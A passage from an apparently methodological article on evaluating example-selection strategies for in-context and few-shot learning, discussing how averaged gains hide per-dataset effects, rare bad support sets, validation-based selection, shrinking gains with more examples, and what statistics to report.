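The two means are almost identical, but they come from different places. For Qwen, MNLI and NL2Bash supply 71% of the total gain, while Llama gained nothing on NL2Bash. (The paper also gives a second, higher random baseline for Qwen on MNLI, which would reduce that gain to 15.7 points.)

Averaging over splits can hide a gain in the same way. If a strategy gains 5 points on one split and nothing on the other four, its average gain is 1 point with a 95% interval of ±2.8 points, so the evaluator would report no significant gain. Perhaps that split had many mislabelled examples in its pool and the strategy avoided them, but the gain could equally be chance. The evaluator can find out by inspecting the pool and drawing more splits.

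### Fewer very bad support sets

Suppose random selection scores 82% with eight of ten support sets and 62% with the other two, while a selection strategy scores 78.5% with all ten. The strategy's average is only half a point higher, 78.5% against 78%. But someone who labels just one set of 25 examples has a one-in-five chance of getting 62% with random selection, a risk the strategy removes.

Averaging each run over five splits first, as in the selection study, would hide this risk. A run would average 62% only if its sets on all five splits were bad, which happens about three times in 10,000. The evaluator has to look at results for individual support sets to see it. Rare failures also take many runs to find. If one set in 20 is bad, there is a 60% chance that ten runs include no bad set, and an 8% chance that 50 runs include none.

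How much a mean gain matters to a user also depends on how widely the scores of random selection vary. Zhang and colleagues tested their selected examples on two commercial models and averaged the scores over nine datasets. The gains were similar, at 1.8 points on Qwen-turbo and 2.3 on GLM-4-flash. But the scores of the five random sets had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on Qwen-turbo and 2.2 on GLM-4-flash. If those scores follow a bell curve, a random set would beat the selected one about 15% of the time on GLM-4-flash and almost never on Qwen-turbo. Five sets give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the difference between the two models is large.

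### Good sets that validation can find

An average over ten random example sets gives the performance a user can expect from picking one without testing it. A user with validation data can try all ten and keep the best, but the average does not include the gain from doing this.

The size of the gain depends on how precisely validation can tell the sets apart. Let τ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between sets, and σ the standard deviation of the validation error. If both follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the validation score of the best of N sets exceeds the average by

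apparent lead = m × √(τ² + σ²)

where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, or 1.54 for ten draws. Only the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is real, so

true gain = m × τ²/√(τ² + σ²)

With τ = 2 points, ten sets and about 80% accuracy, the results are:

| Validation answers per set | Validation error (standard deviation) | Apparent lead | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
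| 80 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

With 80 answers per set, reporting the selected set's validation score would exaggerate the gain almost sixfold. Reporting only the average of random selection would miss a real gain of 1.3 points. Scoring the selected set on separate test data avoids both errors. Using the same validation questions for every set also helps, as in any paired comparison.

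Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, measured a gain of this kind in robot control. Their model uses recorded demonstrations of a task as examples, without updating its parameters. For each of seven simulated tasks, they drew ten random pools of five demonstrations, tried each pool ten times and kept the best. From new starting positions, the selected pools succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% for random pools. The search gained 6 points on average even though ten trials measured each pool so imprecisely that chance explained 73 to 100% of the apparent differences between pools. Single searches were unreliable, and Li and colleagues first concluded from one that the approach failed, then changed their minds after repeating it.

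A set of examples that works well for one model may not work well for another. Zhang and colleagues used a small model to pick the best of five random sets. The chosen sets gained 1.6 and 1.4 points on larger models from the same two families, but their average gain across five commercial models was zero.

### Gains that shrink as examples are added

In the selection study, the gains depended most on the number of examples. With one example per class, ACSESS beat the reused random set by up to 4 points in in-context learning and up to 7 points in gradient-based learning. With more than 30 to 40 examples per class, it no longer had an advantage in gradient-based learning. Averaging over settings can hide this kind of change. If a strategy gains 4 points with one example, 2 with five and nothing with 40, its average gain is 2 points, which understates the gain with one example and overstates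 it with 40.

Pecher and colleagues also compared all the strategies at five and ten examples per class. Adding examples helped classic selection more than it helped the strategies, so their gains over it shrank. The reported p-value for this change is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not measure how much the gains shrank.

Some of the gain must disappear as a strategy selects more of a limited labelled pool, since a strategy that picks 200 examples from a pool of 200 picks all of them. But this explains only part of the decline. If accuracy followed the average quality of the chosen examples, and quality followed a bell curve, picking the best 40 of 200 would still give about 60% of the gain from picking the best five. More likely, a large random set already contains most of what the model can learn from the pool.

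The robot study used a much smaller pool of 20 demonstrations per task. Li and colleagues rated each demonstration by how often the robot succeeded with random pools that contained it, then compared the top-rated demonstrations with those that looked most like the current scene. The lead over random pools follows from their other results.

| Demonstrations in the pool | Lead over similar-looking ones | Lead over random ones |
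|---|---|---|
| 3 | +12.9 | +15.0 |
| 5 | +11.8 | +10.0 |
| 10 | +0.7 | +5.7 |

Li and colleagues describe the effect as flat for pools of three to five demonstrations and gone at ten. It looks more like a gradual decline when measured against random pools. The error bars, at about ±7 points, are too wide to tell which description is right, but the choice of baseline clearly affects the answer. Two pools of ten drawn from the same 20 demonstrations also share five on average, which limits how different they can be.

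### Long prompts

Language models can now read prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, and several studies have examined whether example selection still matters at that length. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that retrieving examples similar to each query far outperformed random selection in short prompts, but the gap narrowed as prompts grew.

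In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared four selection methods with random selection on 18 datasets and three models, using 64 examples per prompt. Out of 54 comparisons per method, the four methods significantly beat random selection in 5, 7, 3 and 3. They conclude that selection offers almost no reliable benefit at this prompt length, and suggest this is because 64 examples typically spanned over 80% of the volume that the whole dataset occupies in a model's numerical representation of the texts.

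Their totals may hide a real gain in classification. The method that picks diverse examples won seven comparisons overall, six of them among the 15 in classification. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, six or more wins would occur about once in 20,000 evaluations. But the 15 comparisons use the same five datasets on three models, so they are not independent, and two favourable datasets could account for all six wins. Even so, finding that diverse examples help on two of five classification datasets would lead to different advice than finding that selection rarely helps.

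The lack of wins elsewhere is weaker evidence than it looks, because too few runs could have hidden a gain. Baek and colleagues ran translation and summarisation only three times each. With three runs per method, an ordinary t-test detects a difference only if it exceeds about 2.3 standard deviations of a single run, compared with 0.9 for the ten runs they used in classification.

How quickly selection loses its value depends on the dataset. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that random selection roughly caught up with similarity selection by 200 examples on three of four datasets. The exception was TREC, a set of questions with 50 possible labels, some of which a random prompt may miss. If all 50 were equally common, 50 random examples would cover about 64% of them and 200 would cover 98%. Rare labels would need more examples.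 In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which uses language models to detect promotion of illicit goods and services, retrieved examples kept a substantial lead over random ones at every prompt length tested.

Comparing methods at equal prompt lengths can also miss the practical choice between selecting examples and adding more. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B with 128 and 1,024 examples:

| Dataset | Random, 128 | Selected, 128 | Random, 1,024 | Selected, 1,024 |
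|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 61.6 | 77.3 | 55.1 | 58.9 |
| HellaSwag | 86.6 | 87.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| Break | 36.7 | 37.1 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
| SMCalFlow | 38.2 | 40.2 | 52.7 | 52.8 |

The average gain from selection fell from 4.8 points to 1.4. On MNLI, however, 128 selected examples beat 1,024 random ones by 22 points, because the longer prompt made the model perform worse. On SMCalFlow, 1,024 random examples beat 128 selected ones by more than 12 points.

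Gains also vary with the model and with what the examples are used for. In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022) trained a selection rule that improved GPT-2 by 5.8% on average on new tasks, but the improvement diminished on larger GPT-3 models. The gain from ACSESS, however, was about as large on Gemma-3 as on the older Mistral. In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) studied language models that write extra training texts for a classifier. Choosing the prompt examples non-randomly seldom helped, and then only slightly, although it helped more when the test data differed from the training data.

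### A significant gain can be tiny

Repetition can also make a trivial gain look established. Pecher and colleagues report as significant an average lead of 0.16 points for ACSESS over CASE, the best of the strategies designed for in-context learning. With 80 queries per task, that is about one extra correct answer every eight tasks.

If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 2 points across independent runs, an average lead of 0.16 points becomes significant at the 5% level after about 600 runs. The additional runs make the estimate of the lead more precise, but they don't make a lead of that size more useful.

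It is also smaller than the 0.46 points by which reused random sets beat classic selection on one model, even though the random sets had no real advantage. The comparison with CASE may be more precise than that one if both strategies ran on the same splits and tasks. But a variant of ACSESS that weights its strategies equally scored 0.17 points below CASE and took about a quarter less GPU time to select its examples. With differences this small, computing time is a better reason than the p-value to prefer one of the three.

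### Why the average says little about one task

Even a substantial average gain is a poor predictor of the result on a single task. If a strategy gains 1.5 points on average and the gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 8 points, it improves results on only about 57% of tasks.

Shimabucoro and colleagues point out that averages suit applications with many small tasks, such as a recommendation system in which every user is a task and a few poor results are acceptable. Averages are less suitable in medicine when each task is to detect a different disease, because a method with a good average may still fail systematically on one disease.

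A user with a single task usually has no large query set and has to judge the model with the same few labelled examples that trained it. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested how well this works for five image-classification methods, with five classes and five examples per class. On miniImageNet, prototypical networks had an average accuracy of 66.1%, and five-fold cross-validation on the 25 support examples estimated 64.0%. These averages are close because errors on single tasks largely cancelled, but the estimate for a single task was wrong by 9.0 points on average. Most of that error is unavoidable, since scoring 25 independent examples at this accuracy alone produces an average error of 7.6 points.

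They also used these estimates to choose the best of the five methods for each task. On miniImageNet, the best way of choosing reached 64.3%, less than the 66.1% from always using prototypical networks. On another dataset, CIFAR-FS, it reached 73.4%, compared with 72.1% for the best single method. Choosing in hindsight, using the query sets, would have given upper limits of 71.4% and 80.1%, but these are too high because the same queries were used to pick the best method and to score it.

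In the preprint, Shimabucoro and colleagues concluded that existing techniques were unlikely to make it possible to choose effectively between methods. In the published version, they conclude that existing techniques provide enough information to choose a method for a single task.

### What to report beside the mean

Four additions would let readers see most of what an average hides:

- The difference on each dataset, with its own error bar. A reused random set, compared with classic selection, gives a useful check on the size of the noise.
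- A low quantile of the scores from single support sets, such as the 10th percentile, calculated before any averaging over splits. With 50 runs, only about five scores lie below it, so it needs an error bar too.
- The share of runs in which the strategy beat random selection, with a description of those runs.
- The gain at several numbers of examples, including one per class and the largest number that a user could afford to label.

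If users are likely to have validation data, the evaluator should also compare against the best of several random sets, chosen on that data and scored on test data.

Every extra breakdown of the results is another opportunity to find a pattern by chance. Testing 19 strategies on 14 datasets gives 266 comparisons. If no strategy had any effect, about 13 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level, and about half of those would look like gains. The evaluator should name the subgroups before seeing the results, for example noisy and clean datasets, and test whether the gain differs between them. A gain that is significant in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ, because the two gains may be nearly equal.

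Cochran's Q tests whether gains differ between datasets by more than their error bars would explain. For gains dᵢ with standard errors sᵢ and a weighted average d̄,

Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²/sᵢ²

where each gain has the weight 1/sᵢ². If the true gain is the same everywhere, Q is about equal to the number of datasets minus one. In the robot study, the lead of the top-rated demonstrations over similar-looking ones ranged from −12.5 to +30 points across 19 tasks. It would be tempting to explain why the method failed on three tasks and excelled on others. But Q was 20.4, close to the 18 expected from noise alone, with a p-value of 0.31. With only 40 trials per task, the test could easily miss moderate differences, so the result doesn't show that the gain is the same on every task.

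Li and colleagues also list six conclusions they drew during the study and later withdrew. In one case, a measure seemed to predict where similarity would help, but its correlation with the results fell from 0.999 to 0.925 and then 0.837 as they added tasks. In another, they thought the type of task explained when similarity worked. They named one further task in advance to test this idea, and the result contradicted it.
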